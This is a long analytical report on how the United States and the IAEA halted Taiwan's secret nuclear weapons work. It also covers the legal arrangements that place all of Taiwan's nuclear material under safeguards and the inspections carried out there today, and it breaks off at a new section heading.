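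Chang rejects the charge. He believes his actions were "good for the people of Taiwan" and kept the peace with China, and that developing "any kind of deadly weapon was nonsense". NDTV's *Chang Hsein-yi Almost Made Taiwan a Nuclear Power* also quotes him as saying "I believe we are all Chinese", which is unlikely to win over people in Taiwan who see themselves as a separate nation. James Lilley, a former CIA station chief in Beijing, said the case deserved public recognition as a success.

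The claim that he averted a war is plausible but impossible to test. China has said that a nuclear-armed Taiwan would give it a legitimate reason to attack, and the most dangerous time would have been the months between deciding to build a bomb and having one that worked. Taiwan might have finished the plant, kept it secret and never ordered a bomb built. But its plan depended on Beijing not finding out, and since the CIA could learn the secret from INER's deputy director, China might have learned it too.

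## Was it inspectors, intelligence or dependence on the United States that stopped the weapons work?

The weapons work stopped mainly because Taiwan depended on the United States. Taipei gave way each time because it could not risk losing American support. But Washington could stop only the work it knew about, and it learned of that work from IAEA inspectors, its own visiting experts and informants inside Taiwan. The pressure did not remove Taipei's reasons for wanting a bomb, and suspect work resumed after several promises. As far as anyone has shown, it ended only in 1988, when the United States insisted on putting the equipment out of use.

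### What Washington could withhold

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, so a country that owns one must either enrich uranium itself, which alarms other governments, or import the fuel. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted only twelve countries that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while thirty-one had nuclear power. In the 1970s buyers had even less choice, because the United States supplied most of the fuel on sale outside the communist countries.

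Miller argues that nuclear power can restrain a government that wants weapons, because it gives foreign intelligence agencies something to watch and makes sanctions more expensive. Taiwan is one of five countries in his data that began building power reactors after starting a weapons programme, which gave Washington more to threaten while the secret work was under way. According to Burr, the Taiwanese atomic energy official Victor Cheng was in Washington in May 1977 to discuss the licence for the island's first nuclear power reactor, weeks after Taiwan had shut down the TRR at American insistence.

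| What Washington could withhold | How the loss would have hurt | Why Washington might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Power stations would have stopped once they had used up their stocks | The effect would take months, and ordinary electricity users would suffer |
| Export licences for reactors and parts | New power stations would have stalled, and old ones would have lacked spares | American manufacturers would lose business |
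| Arms and military technology | Taiwan's forces would have fallen further behind China's | A weaker Taiwan would have more reason to want a bomb |
| The security guarantee | Taiwan would have faced China alone | Other allies would notice, and Washington could carry out the threat only once |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made American nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied. The act also forced a renegotiation of the cooperation agreement with Taiwan, which limited how much reactor fuel the United States could provide.

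American officials used the renegotiation to get more than safeguards. According to Burr, the new agreement was to include a confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the NPT and by the secret understandings of 1976–78. This would make promises Chiang Ching-kuo had made in a crisis a condition of routine dealings between the two sides. They may not have settled the assurance until late spring 1980.

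Licences could also serve as rewards. In 1980 American officials in Taipei supported an INER request for fuel because they hoped approval would turn the institute towards the needs of Taiwan Power, the electricity company.

Withdrawing the security guarantee was the biggest threat the United States could make and the hardest to use. According to a 2019 Taipei Times column, the United States stationed forces in Taiwan under a defence treaty from 1955 to 1979. It gave up both for the sake of relations with Beijing. After that, Taiwan could still lose arms sales and a vaguer American interest in its safety. Albright and Stricker add that a break with the United States would have cut Taiwan off from critical imports for its defence and civilian industries.

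It is unclear how much of this Washington threatened. The threats Burr reports concern nuclear supplies, but Secretary of State Vance's letter of September 1978, which was still secret when Burr wrote, may have contained stronger ones.

### What the inspectors contributed

American experts made at least six visits between 1973 and 1982, but each visit had to be arranged, and in 1978 the director of the Chungshan institute did not want them there. The IAEA had a standing right to inspect the TRR, which Canada, not the United States, had supplied, and after 1977 it had more cameras recording between visits.

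The IAEA's Board could also have found that Taiwan had violated safeguards. Canadian or West German officials would have found such a ruling harder to dismiss than an American accusation, which they might have suspected of serving American exporters. The Board never made one, and Washington did not ask it to. According to The Diplomat, the State Department wanted to spare Taiwan public embarrassment. The possibility of a ruling may still have worried Taipei, since a safeguards violation was grounds for suspending exports under the 1978 act.

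Albright and Stricker credit the IAEA with detecting suspicious activity at several key points, but say it missed some under a weak safeguards agreement. Inspections probably also shaped the programme, though less visibly. Taiwan could not stockpile separated plutonium without a serious risk of discovery while inspectors were counting fuel rods. It could avoid that risk by leaving the rods in place until the last moment.

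In 1985, according to Albright and Stricker, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months. Taiwan's military believed the island could hold out for about that long after a Chinese attack began, so the rods might not have left the pond until a war had started.

### What only an insider could reveal

Hau's order and much of the other work left nothing for an inspector to measure. Albright and Stricker describe a "largely virtual program" that relied on computer simulations and tests with high explosives, because Taiwan had decided early on against a full-scale nuclear test. A satellite might photograph a test site or a new building at INER, but somebody had to explain what they were for.

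Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, could do that in the 1980s. Many people believe he was already an American spy in the 1970s, but Albright and Stricker maintain that he was not, so the United States probably had at least one other source then. If so, an unknown person may deserve some credit for the "conclusive evidence" of 1976 that INER was seeking reprocessing technology.

They also say that Washington decided to act in 1987 for a political reason. Chiang was dying, Taiwan was preparing to move from martial law to democracy, and the Reagan administration feared that Hau would seize power and order the bomb built, a danger that fuel records could not have revealed.

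This account needs some caution because it relies heavily on Chang, whom the book calls a patriot. The book also uses the case to argue for more pressure on Iran and North Korea. In *Review Essay*, Ordeman (2023) gave the book two stars out of five but accepted that it adds to existing Cold War case studies.

Knowledge alone did not stop the weapons work. The American embassy knew about President Chiang Kai-shek's nuclear ambitions in 1966, and Taiwan still ordered the TRR from Canada three years later. Dependence on the United States explains why Taipei yielded when confronted, but Taiwan depended heavily on the United States throughout these years, so dependence cannot explain why the work stopped in particular months. Those stops followed discoveries made through intelligence and inspections, which determined when the confrontations came.

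### How well do theories of allied coercion fit?

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany and concluded that a promise of protection may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, sets out the reasoning. An ally in a dangerous place can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it wants both the guarantee and a bomb. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. To stop such a client, the protector has to combine the threat to leave with a promise to stay if the client complies. This works better the more the client depends on the protector militarily.

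Taiwan fits the first part of the theory well but the second part less well. Chiang gave his broadest promise in September 1978, yet that December the United States announced the end of the defence treaty. Taiwan's return to reprocessing in the 1980s is roughly what the theory would predict after compliance had failed to preserve the treaty. It is harder to explain why Taiwan gave way in 1988, when it had no treaty left to lose. Perhaps the United States had only partly abandoned Taiwan, which could still lose arms sales and reactor fuel.

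Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro put more weight on whether the two allies face the same enemy. In Miller's summary, they argue that an ally has little to gain from a bomb if its protector shares its serious threats and can deal with them. Miller objects that West Germany wanted nuclear weapons even though the United States had stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there and shared its fear of the Soviet Union. The theory fits Taiwan better after 1972, when the United States was courting the government Taiwan feared most, than in the 1960s, when Taiwan began its programme even though both still regarded China as an enemy. The theory's defenders could reply that China's first nuclear test had made the United States less able to deal with the threat.

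Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have deterred governments from starting weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible, but have failed to halt programmes already under way. The successes are hard to see because sanctions are never imposed on a government that the threat deters. Governments that go ahead anyway tend to be those that can withstand sanctions.

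Taiwan started weapons work before the threat was credible, so it could have misjudged how Washington would react. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of Miller's doctoral work, describes Taiwan and South Korea as holding back even after starting because they did not want to damage relations with the United States. One reviewer in ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9*, a discussion of Miller's later book, called his archival evidence on Taiwan and three other countries impressive.

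The dates are a problem for this account, because by 1978 Taiwan had seen how Washington would react, and it still went on to build a new plant. Miller's review of Gerzhoy suggests that clients fail to foresee such pressure because they may gamble on secrecy, hope to bargain with the programme, or doubt the threat. In the 1980s Taiwan could hardly doubt the threat, and it could not bargain with a plant it was hiding. It was probably gambling on secrecy, and sanctions can stop a hidden programme only if intelligence detects it.

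### South Korea and Pakistan

South Korea began its programme after President Nixon announced in 1970 that he would withdraw an American division. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The Ford administration threatened to block financing for a Korean power station, pressed the foreign suppliers to pull out, and shelved further troop cuts. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, and France eventually withdrew from the reprocessing deal.

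This was closer to Gerzhoy's formula than anything Taiwan received, because the reassurance was real, though fragile. When President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops, Korean officials again hinted at nuclear weapons. Carter dropped the plan. South Korea's known violations in the 1980s were small laboratory experiments, while Taiwan was building a plant. The two cases suggest that reassurance made the difference, but they cannot prove it.

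Pakistan was a client of the United States that could wait out American pressure. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, found that the United States tried to stop Pakistan from acquiring a bomb and, when that failed, tried to prevent tests and further steps towards usable weapons. American opposition helped to deny Pakistan a French reprocessing plant, but Pakistan could enrich uranium in centrifuges instead, a route that needs no reactor and is much easier to hide.

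Washington also needed Pakistan. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army. Taiwan had nothing comparable to offer, and the United States had a strategic reason to stop its weapons work, since a Taiwanese bomb would have damaged the new American relationship with Beijing. Albright and Stricker report that American and Chinese officials shared limited information about Taiwan's nuclear work at meetings called "Opera Organizations".

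So a client's dependence on its protector stops weapons work only if the protector cares more about preventing a bomb than about anything else it wants from the client.

### Why did Taipei keep starting again?

Anyone who credits American leverage with success has to explain this record:

| Taipei's promise | What Washington learned next | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1973: it will not buy the German reprocessing plant | October 1973: approaches to Belgian and French firms | About 8 months |
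| November 1973: it has "definitely dropped" the idea of a plant | Summer 1976: new talks about a plant | More than 2½ years |
| September 1976: no reprocessing activities | January 1977: contact with a Dutch firm | Less than 4 months |
| April 1977: it accepts much wider limits | Summer 1978: a scientist working on laser enrichment | More than a year |
| September 1978: no research on enrichment or reprocessing | Early 1988: unfinished hot cells at INER | More than 9 years |

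On this evidence, Taipei treated each promise as a way to get through a crisis. It may also have responded to pressure by hiding its work better. In 1973 it was openly discussing a commercial plant, and by the 1980s it was building its own in secret. The longest gap in the table may therefore reflect better concealment more than better behaviour. Without Chang, Washington might have had no occasion to use its leverage.

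Taiwan's motive for seeking nuclear weapons certainly persisted. In March 1977, between two American protests, Ambassador Unger asked Chiang about his statement that Taiwan had a "nuclear weapons capability" but did not intend to produce weapons. Chiang agreed to stop saying this, but that did not mean he had changed his mind. As late as July 1995, after Chinese missiles had landed near the island, President Lee Teng-hui publicly suggested that Taiwan should reconsider the question of nuclear weapons. He later said that Taiwan had the ability to develop them but would not do so.

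One reply is that the delay was worthwhile. In 1972, American analysts thought Taiwan might have a deliverable weapon in 1978 or later. In 1988, it still had no plant that could separate enough plutonium for one. Each time Washington blocked a foreign purchase, INER had to find another supplier or do the work itself. But the effort did not shrink steadily. Albright and Stricker describe the 1980s plant as relatively large.

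Albright and Stricker also blame the terms of the 1977 agreement. It banned nuclear research in military programmes and secret military research in nuclear ones, which they consider an innovation, but it contained ambiguities that Taiwan could interpret in its own favour. On this view, the leverage worked but the agreement was poorly drafted. This is only partly convincing, because a government that wanted to comply would not have looked for ambiguities.

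The 1988 settlement relied much less on Taiwan's promises. Taiwan shut down the reactor, gave up its heavy water and filled the unfinished plant with concrete. According to Albright and Stricker, filling the plant took fifty truckloads and most of the island's concrete production for a day. They think Taiwan is unlikely ever to rebuild the programme and would need several years if it tried, so the United States would have much longer to notice and respond.

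They conclude that a country can give up a weapons programme before anyone has solved its security problem. Taiwan's case supports this, but someone has to keep watching afterwards. The objection is right that the promises were worth little without inspection, but it does not show that the leverage failed, because the same leverage eventually got the equipment removed.

### The protector as part of the problem

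Doubt about American protection helped to start the programme. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, leaders in Taipei could see that the United States might hesitate to risk a nuclear war for them. According to the American intelligence estimate of November 1972, they were asking how long they could count on "all-out US support". In February 1977, when Washington was planning to break relations, Unger warned that Taiwan's actions would probably depend on how secure it felt.

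The same doubt about American protection made the pressure effective. A government confident of that protection might have defied Washington, but Taipei could not assume that the United States would defend it anyway. Each American step towards Beijing gave Taipei more reason to want a bomb and left it less able to risk the support that remained.

The threat to withdraw American support could restrain Taipei only as long as that support was worth having. The official who argued for nuclear weapons in January 1979 seems to have thought it would soon be worthless. Arms sales under the Taiwan Relations Act gave Taipei a reason to disagree with him, so the act probably helped non-proliferation as well as Taiwan's defence.

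Critics see the result as unfair. The Taipei Times columnist, drawing on Albright and Stricker's book, complained that the United States had used its power to strip Taiwan of strategic capabilities and left it with a law that is a poor substitute for an alliance. The Diplomat considers American concern about proliferation genuine, but also notes that ending the programme kept Taipei dependent on Washington for its security. The complaint has merit, but it assumes that Taiwan could have built a working bomb without provoking the attack it feared.

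### Did authoritarian rule make it easier to comply?

Burr thinks Taiwan's leaders could accept US demands more easily because they could make nuclear decisions without regard to public opinion. The events of 1977 support him. Unger received his instructions on 26 March, and Taiwan apparently put its acceptance into a note dated 12 April, 17 days later. An elected government would have struggled to close a national laboratory, stop a reactor and accept foreign inspection of its research that quickly. It also could not easily have told the reactor's staff that they were doing routine maintenance.

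But secrecy also made the promises easier to break. Taiwan had no free press or opposition to ask what INER was building, and a general could order the institute to prepare for weapons production without a public debate. One-man rule also made the arrangement depend on Chiang's health. If Albright and Stricker are right about Hau, Washington was more afraid that Chiang would die than that he would deceive it. By the time Lee took over, Taiwan was becoming more open, and within weeks newspapers in Taipei were speculating about what Chang had known.

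## How did an agreement about American supplies come to cover everything in Taiwan?

Taiwan and the United States treat every nuclear item on the island as if the United States had supplied it. This legal fiction extends the safeguards in the 1971 trilateral agreement, which were written for American supplies, to the whole nuclear programme. For more than thirty years, this treatment depended on practice and on promises that were partly secret. An agreement between AIT and TECRO, in force since June 2014, made it a legal duty.

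### Why other countries needed the American inventory

After 1971 Taiwan could not get the full-scope safeguards agreement that the NPT requires. Van Doren, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in a 1970s memo that Taiwan's efforts to get one had been "totally frustrated". He explained that the IAEA's Board would clearly not approve any more agreements with the Republic of China, including trilateral ones. Taiwan had to rely on the two agreements it already had.

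This was a problem for any other country that wanted to sell to Taiwan. Parties to the NPT may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards will apply. A West German supplier had no agreement of its own and no prospect of getting one. The White House explained to Congress in 2014 that, without a workaround, only the United States could trade directly with Taiwan and still meet its obligations.

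By the early 1980s, the United States had decided to let other countries' exports to Taiwan count as American on agreed terms, rather than keep the market to itself. It wanted terms that would prevent foreign companies from undercutting American ones through unfair trade or leaving the United States with the costs of their sales. It made agreements or other arrangements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The IAEA receives reports of these countries' exports as American supplies, even if the goods never enter American territory.

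Taiwan also had to agree to treat nuclear items from other sources as if they were American. In secret notes in 1977, it agreed to put all its nuclear facilities under the US–Taiwan cooperation agreement. By 2014, according to the White House, it had accepted that all nuclear material, facilities and equipment on the island counted as American, whatever their origin.

For reactor fuel, this fiction was close to the truth. In 2014 Taiwan's natural uranium came mainly from Australia and Canada, and American and European companies enriched it. But American factories made all the fuel, so even Canadian uranium enriched in Europe arrived from the United States. The fiction was further from the truth when another country wanted to ship something directly, especially a whole reactor.

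### How the agreements survived 1979

On 1 January 1979 the United States stopped recognising the government with which it had made both nuclear agreements. If the cooperation agreement had lapsed, the trilateral agreement would have lapsed too, and the Board was unlikely to approve a replacement.

Congress looked into the problem while drafting the Taiwan Relations Act. *Taiwan Legislation* (1979), the record of House hearings held that February, includes written questions on nuclear supply and safeguards from the committee's chairman, Clement Zablocki, the State Department's answers, and a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

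Section 4(c) of the act approved the continuation of all agreements between the United States and the Republic of China that were in force at the end of 1978, unless and until they were lawfully terminated. This covered the nuclear agreements without naming them. The 2013 AIT–TECRO agreement cites this section and records that the 1972 cooperation agreement and the trilateral agreement "have continued in force according to their terms".

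An American law could settle only whether the United States still considered itself bound. That was enough, because the IAEA was already applying an agreement with Taiwan even though its Board had removed Taiwan's representatives, and Taiwan had no reason to object. The solution probably lasted longer than anyone intended. Washington and Taipei began renegotiating in 1978 but evidently never finished, since the 1972 text stayed in force until 2014.

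### The West German reactors

In 1980 West German companies were looking for work on Taiwan's reactor projects, and their government wanted to be sure that safeguards would apply. According to Burr, IAEA officials told the Germans they could add their exports to the trilateral inventory. The agency evidently did not mind where an item had come from. German diplomats took the idea to the State Department, which told its embassy in Bonn about it on 3 July.

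Listing a German reactor as American raised questions that listing a shipment of uranium did not. If the IAEA stopped inspecting in Taiwan, the United States would have to consider fallback safeguards (its own inspections) at a plant sold by a foreign competitor, and it might also have to deal with decades of used fuel. American officials therefore had to decide what to ask of a foreign supplier that added "major new facilities" to the list.

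A committee from the State Department, the Department of Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had drawn up conditions by 22 August. The United States and Taiwan would both have to approve each German addition. Taiwan's non-proliferation assurances to Washington would apply to the German items. All three sides would also have to consider fallback safeguards, the disposal of used fuel, and what to do if Taiwan violated IAEA safeguards.

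West Germany's reply was not available when Burr wrote, but the two governments did reach an agreement. They exchanged letters in Washington on 5 November 1981 about listing German reactors supplied to the Taiwan Power Company on the trilateral inventory, according to the title of an entry in the UN's treaty collection (*No. 26978. United States of America and Federal Republic of Germany*). The negotiations had taken sixteen months. West Germany presumably accepted most of what Washington wanted, since it had no other way to make the sale.

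Taiwan never got a German reactor. The six power reactors that the White House listed in 2014 came from the American companies General Electric and Westinghouse, and so did the designs for two more under construction. The 1981 letters therefore show that the trilateral agreement could cover another country's reactor on paper, but the three governments never had to share responsibility for a problem at one.

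The Germans may also have wondered whether the United States would treat them fairly, since the office setting terms for German exporters was also handling an American exporter's licence application. On 27 August 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) sent the State Department an application from Westinghouse to export fuel for "Taiwan Units 7 and 8". Westinghouse needed the licence by March 1981, or Taiwan would disqualify its bid. The letter went to G. F. Helfrich, who had circulated the conditions for the Germans five days earlier. It does not mention the Germans, who may have been seeking different work.

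### The terms for European uranium

Washington eventually agreed terms for European uranium in notes exchanged with Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom on 21 July 1999. The notes cover uranium enriched by Urenco, which has plants in all three countries. The terms have applied since May 2000, and Overheid.nl's *Notawisselingen tussen de regeringen van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1999) gives the full text.

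The uranium goes to the United States, where a factory makes it into fuel, and then to Taiwan. The United States guarantees that the cooperation agreement and the trilateral agreement will cover the uranium there and any plutonium that forms in it. Every year the United States sends the three European governments a list of what is in Taiwan. It must consult them before agreeing to any reprocessing of this material in Taiwan, or to any enrichment to 20 per cent or more.

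The notes also require the European governments to make Urenco bear part of the cost if the United States has to carry out fallback safeguards or take the material back. Urenco's share is proportional to how much of the fuel's value came from enrichment rather than fabrication, so if enrichment accounted for 60 per cent, Urenco would pay 60 per cent of the bill. This addressed the American worry about having to pay for other countries' sales.

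Officials were willing to stretch old paperwork a long way. Taiwan's promise to guard the uranium against theft comes from a letter of 26 October 1978 from the "Embassy of the Republic of China", which the notes put in quotation marks. All four governments relied on that letter in 1999, although none of them recognised the Republic of China by then.

### The letters of 1998

By then safeguards covered every nuclear item that Taiwan had reported, but they gave inspectors little help in finding unreported items. The Additional Protocol was meant to help with that. Normally, though, a government has to sign its own protocol and get the Board's approval, and Taiwan could not do either.

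The agency and Taiwan exchanged letters instead. On 25 March 1998, according to the White House, the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards wrote to the chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council and proposed applying the protocol's measures. The chairman accepted on 26 June. Taiwan's was the first nuclear power programme in which the agency used these measures. The NSC, the council's successor, points out that Taiwan adopted them much earlier than most of the agency's members, and presents this as proof of openness.

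Because an IAEA official and a regulator exchanged letters, the agency did not need a signature from a government it does not recognise. It probably also meant that the Board, where Beijing could have objected, did not have to vote on an agreement with Taipei. For sixteen years, however, inspectors' wider access in Taiwan seems to have depended on the regulator's one reply, and a regulator can withdraw consent given in a letter more easily than a government can leave a protocol.

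### "No apparent legal obligation"

The wider coverage had a similarly weak legal basis. In the assessment the White House sent to Congress in 2014, the State Department concluded that Taiwan had "no apparent legal obligation" to accept full-scope safeguards, apart from the duties Taiwan believed it had under the NPT.

This seems inconsistent with the American position that the NPT binds Taiwan. The two can be reconciled because inspectors' rights come from a safeguards agreement, not from the treaty alone, and Taiwan never had a full-scope agreement. The secret notes of 1977 are harder to explain, because in them Taiwan promised to put all its facilities under the cooperation agreement. The public assessment does not rely on the notes, perhaps because the State Department's lawyers regarded them as a political promise or could not cite a document that was still classified.

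Suppose INER had designed a small reactor itself and fuelled it with uranium recovered on the island, which it once knew how to extract. If the reactor contained no listed equipment or material, neither of Taiwan's safeguards agreements would have covered it. Inspectors could have inspected it only because Taiwan had agreed to treat everything as if the United States had supplied it. If Taiwan had changed its mind, the IAEA's Board would have had trouble finding a breach, because withdrawing that courtesy would have broken no agreement with the agency. The United States could have protested, but mainly by citing understandings it had kept secret.

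Other countries were relying on the same courtesy. The United States had told at least eight suppliers that the IAEA was applying safeguards to every nuclear facility in Taiwan, which amounted to full-scope safeguards "de facto". The suppliers' justification for exporting to Taiwan depended on that assurance.

The gap also threatened the arrangement under American law, which since 1978 has required a guarantee of full-scope safeguards in any new nuclear cooperation agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons. When the 1972 agreement ended, Washington could not replace it without that guarantee. Without a replacement, Taiwan would have lost its supply of American-made fuel, and the trilateral agreement would have ended too.

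### What the agreement of 2013 changed

AIT and TECRO signed the new agreement in Washington on 20 December 2013, and President Obama sent it to Congress on 7 January 2014 for a review of up to 90 days of continuous session. It entered into force on 22 June 2014, as the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S* (2025) confirms. The new agreement could not start until both sides had completed their formalities and the old one had ended, so a long delay could have left a period with no agreement in force.

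Article 10 makes cooperation conditional on IAEA safeguards covering "all nuclear activities" in Taiwan or under its control elsewhere. It also requires the Additional Protocol's measures, which previously depended on the 1998 letters alone. Taiwan owes both obligations to the United States. The IAEA is not a party to the agreement and continues to work under the 1971 text.

An annex called the Agreed Minute made the old fiction a formal rule. When the agreement took effect, all nuclear material and equipment in Taiwan became subject to it "as though" the United States had supplied them. Since then, nobody may make or import anything more for nuclear use without written consent, and anything approved also becomes subject to the agreement. The INER reactor in the example would therefore need American approval before construction and IAEA safeguards afterwards. AIT and TECRO consented in advance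 to the plutonium that forms in approved fuel, since operators would otherwise need written consent to run a reactor.

The rule even covers some substances that the IAEA does not normally count. They include tritium, which can increase the power of a nuclear explosion, and separated americium, which INER produced in the 1970s. Taiwan records tritium in an inventory that AIT can ask to see.

The signed text requires consent from both sides, while the assessment sent to Congress quotes a version that requires only AIT's consent. Requiring Taiwan's consent is mostly a courtesy, because AIT can refuse under either wording and Taiwan is unlikely to ask to import something it does not want.

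Article 7 bans the technology that caused the trouble in the 1970s and 1980s. Taiwan may not possess any plant for enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel, producing heavy water or making plutonium fuel. It also may not engage in activities "related to" enrichment or reprocessing, which would presumably cover a scientist working on lasers at a military institute. INER may still examine or stabilise used fuel if AIT agrees. Chiang Ching-kuo had made most of these promises in secret notes and letters, but Article 7 is public and there is a stated penalty for breaking it.

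Under Article 11, if Taiwan materially violates the main controls, breaks or ends a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, or sets off a nuclear explosion, the United States may stop cooperating and demand the return of what it supplied, along with any plutonium produced with it. Because everything counts as American, the demand could apparently extend to another country's goods. The United States would have to pay the market value, and if a violation was accidental and fixable, it should try to give Taiwan time to correct it. The right would be difficult to use in full, because a power station can't be shipped back to its manufacturer and even the TRR's used fuel was slow and expensive to move.

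### If the IAEA stopped inspecting

The 1971 agreement already let American inspectors return if the IAEA withdrew. The new one starts from a wider trigger and covers more:

| | Under the 1971 agreement | Under the AIT–TECRO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers American rights | The IAEA takes an item off the inventory | Either side learns that the IAEA "for any reason is not or will not be" applying the required safeguards |
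| What they cover | American supplies and what Taiwan produces with them | All nuclear material and equipment in Taiwan |
| What happens first | The suspended American right revives | The two sides consult and immediately arrange a substitute, with or without the IAEA |
| What the IAEA may tell Washington | What it knows about the items removed | On request, how it is applying safeguards in Taiwan |

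The words "will not be" let the two sides act before the last inspector leaves, for instance if Beijing were about to win a vote in the Board. They would not have to wait for the Board to release the agency from its duties, or judge whether the reasons for doing so were good.

Section 2 of the Agreed Minute would then let the United States review the design of plants, require Taiwan to keep records and produce reports, and send its own inspectors. AIT would choose the inspectors, and TECRO could object to individuals but not "unreasonably". The inspectors could go anywhere necessary to account for the material, and they could install devices such as cameras and take their own measurements. Taiwan could send escorts with them. These rights would lapse only if both sides agreed that a new arrangement with the IAEA had made them unnecessary.

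These powers are better suited to accounting for known material than to finding hidden material, because inspectors get only the access they need for that accounting. The substitute arrangement is supposed to match the coverage of the Additional Protocol, but the text does not specify how American inspectors would search for a hidden laboratory. Taiwan accepted "unlimited access" for American experts in 1977, but it is unclear whether that promise still applies.

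### What depends on Washington

Taiwan needs American consent to buy any reactor, shipment of fuel or major component, whoever sells it. The Agreed Minute forbids either side to use the agreement for unfair commercial advantage. Yet the White House told Congress that the consent rule would let Washington ensure that third-party sales did not put the United States at an economic disadvantage. A European exporter might find it hard to distinguish preventing that disadvantage from seeking an unfair advantage.

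Taiwan also needs permission to send used fuel abroad. At Taiwan's request, AIT agreed in advance to let it ship the fuel to France for storage or reprocessing, which would free space in crowded cooling ponds. The separated plutonium would stay abroad, but the radioactive waste might have to return to Taiwan. The United States can suspend this permission if it sees a serious security concern.

Washington could also end the whole arrangement. AIT can terminate the cooperation agreement on a year's notice, which would remove the basis for the trilateral agreement. Inspections could legally continue, because the controls in Articles 5 to 11 and the Agreed Minute apply for as long as any of the material or equipment remains in Taiwan, and the two sides would have to arrange other safeguards. But the IAEA would need a new agreement to take part, and its Board has shown no sign of wanting one,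 so the Americans would probably have to do the inspections.

Some limits apply to the United States as well. AIT cannot permit Taiwan to enrich uranium unless the two sides first amend Article 7. Under the 1999 notes, Washington must consult Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom before it changes or ends either agreement, but it does not need their approval.

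## What do IAEA inspectors do in Taiwan now, and what can they conclude?

IAEA inspectors in Taiwan check stocks of used fuel, follow its move into dry storage, make a few surprise visits and occasionally look for traces of undeclared work. In the year to June 2025, this took 108 person-days at five sites. For 2025, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in Taiwan remained in peaceful activities, the strongest finding it makes about any country. Taiwan's last power reactor closed in May 2025, but inspections continue because the used fuel, which contains plutonium, is still there.

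### A year of visits

Taiwan's regulator publishes a log of the visits. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan* gives the date, site, purpose and person-days of each one (a person-day is one inspector working for one day). Its 47 entries for July 2024 to June 2025 divide up as follows:

| Purpose | Entries | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Dry storage of used fuel | 14 | 39 |
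| Equipment, technical service and a site survey | 6 | 27 |
| Inventory checks | 15 | 25 |
| Unannounced inspections | 6 | 6 |
| Wider access under the Additional Protocol's measures | 3 | 6 |
| Design checks | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **47** | **108** |

This is about five months' work for one person. Inspectors spent more than half of that time, 56 person-days, at Chinshan, the oldest of the three nuclear power stations. They spent 20 person-days at Maanshan and 18 at Kuosheng. The rest was at two research sites, the National Atomic Research Institute (NARI, formerly INER) and National Tsing Hua University in Hsinchu, which has a small reactor.

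The operator knows roughly when an inventory check is due, so a dishonest operator could prepare for it. Unannounced inspections make such preparation riskier. There were six in this period. In each, one inspector spent one day at one reactor, and five of them were at reactors that had already closed.

Inspectors also still visit the TRR. On 2 May 2025, 37 years after the reactor shut down, they spent two person-days checking that nobody had altered its design.

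Inspectors checked the inventory at NARI's storage warehouse on 24 September and 1 October 2024. That September the regulator approved NARI's plan to export uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, and NARI shipped a first batch, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *2024 Annual Report*. The dates suggest the inspectors were checking the shipment, though the log doesn't include a reason.

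### From the pool to the cask

Used fuel spends years under water before it is cool enough for dry storage. Chinshan began its first transfers with a trial of two casks, which ran from 23 October to 18 December 2024. IAEA inspectors spent 21 person-days on the trial, including three days in September before any fuel moved.

The Nuclear Safety Commission's *核一廠用過核子燃料乾式貯存設施第三組護箱檢查報告* (2025), an inspection report on the third cask, describes how workers move spent fuel into dry storage. They lower a steel canister with 56 slots into the pool and load it with fuel assemblies. They film the number on each assembly with an underwater camera and compare it with the loading plan. Then they lift the canister out, weld on the lid, drain and dry it, and fill it with helium. They put the canister into a concrete cask and drive it to an outdoor pad under police guard.

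The welding matters most for safeguards, because afterwards nobody can count or measure the fuel without cutting the canister open. When fuel is about to become hard to reach, the IAEA usually measures it in the pool, then watches it until it is sealed in. After that it relies on two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera, so that one failure doesn't leave the fuel unwatched. The timing of inspections at Chinshan fits this approach. Taiwan Power worked on the third cask from 5 May to 2 June 2025, and the inspectors came on 28–30 April, 6 May, 27 May and 2–3 June.

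A mistake at this stage would be expensive. An assembly of the type used at Chinshan typically contains about 180 kg of uranium when new, and a little under 1 per cent of that weight ends up as plutonium. For a full canister, that gives roughly:

56 × 180 kg × 0.9% ≈ 90 kg of plutonium

The plutonium in one canister is about 11 times the IAEA's significant quantity. If the agency lost confidence in the canister's seals, it would have to find a way to check all of that plutonium again.

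The regulator's inspectors were mainly concerned with safety. They found that Taiwan Power had begun welding before staff had signed off on every check, and that draining had started 88 hours after the canister left the water, past the 82-hour limit. They had no complaint about the fuel records, which are what the IAEA needs.

By January 2026 Taiwan Power had loaded nine canisters at Chinshan, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Welcoming the Year of the Horse* (2026). The first three took the IAEA about 11 person-days each. At that rate the next six would have taken nearly 70 person-days, although the agency may well have needed fewer once the work became routine. Taiwan Power began building a similar store at Kuosheng in January 2025, so dry storage will probably occupy inspectors for years.

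### Looking for undeclared work

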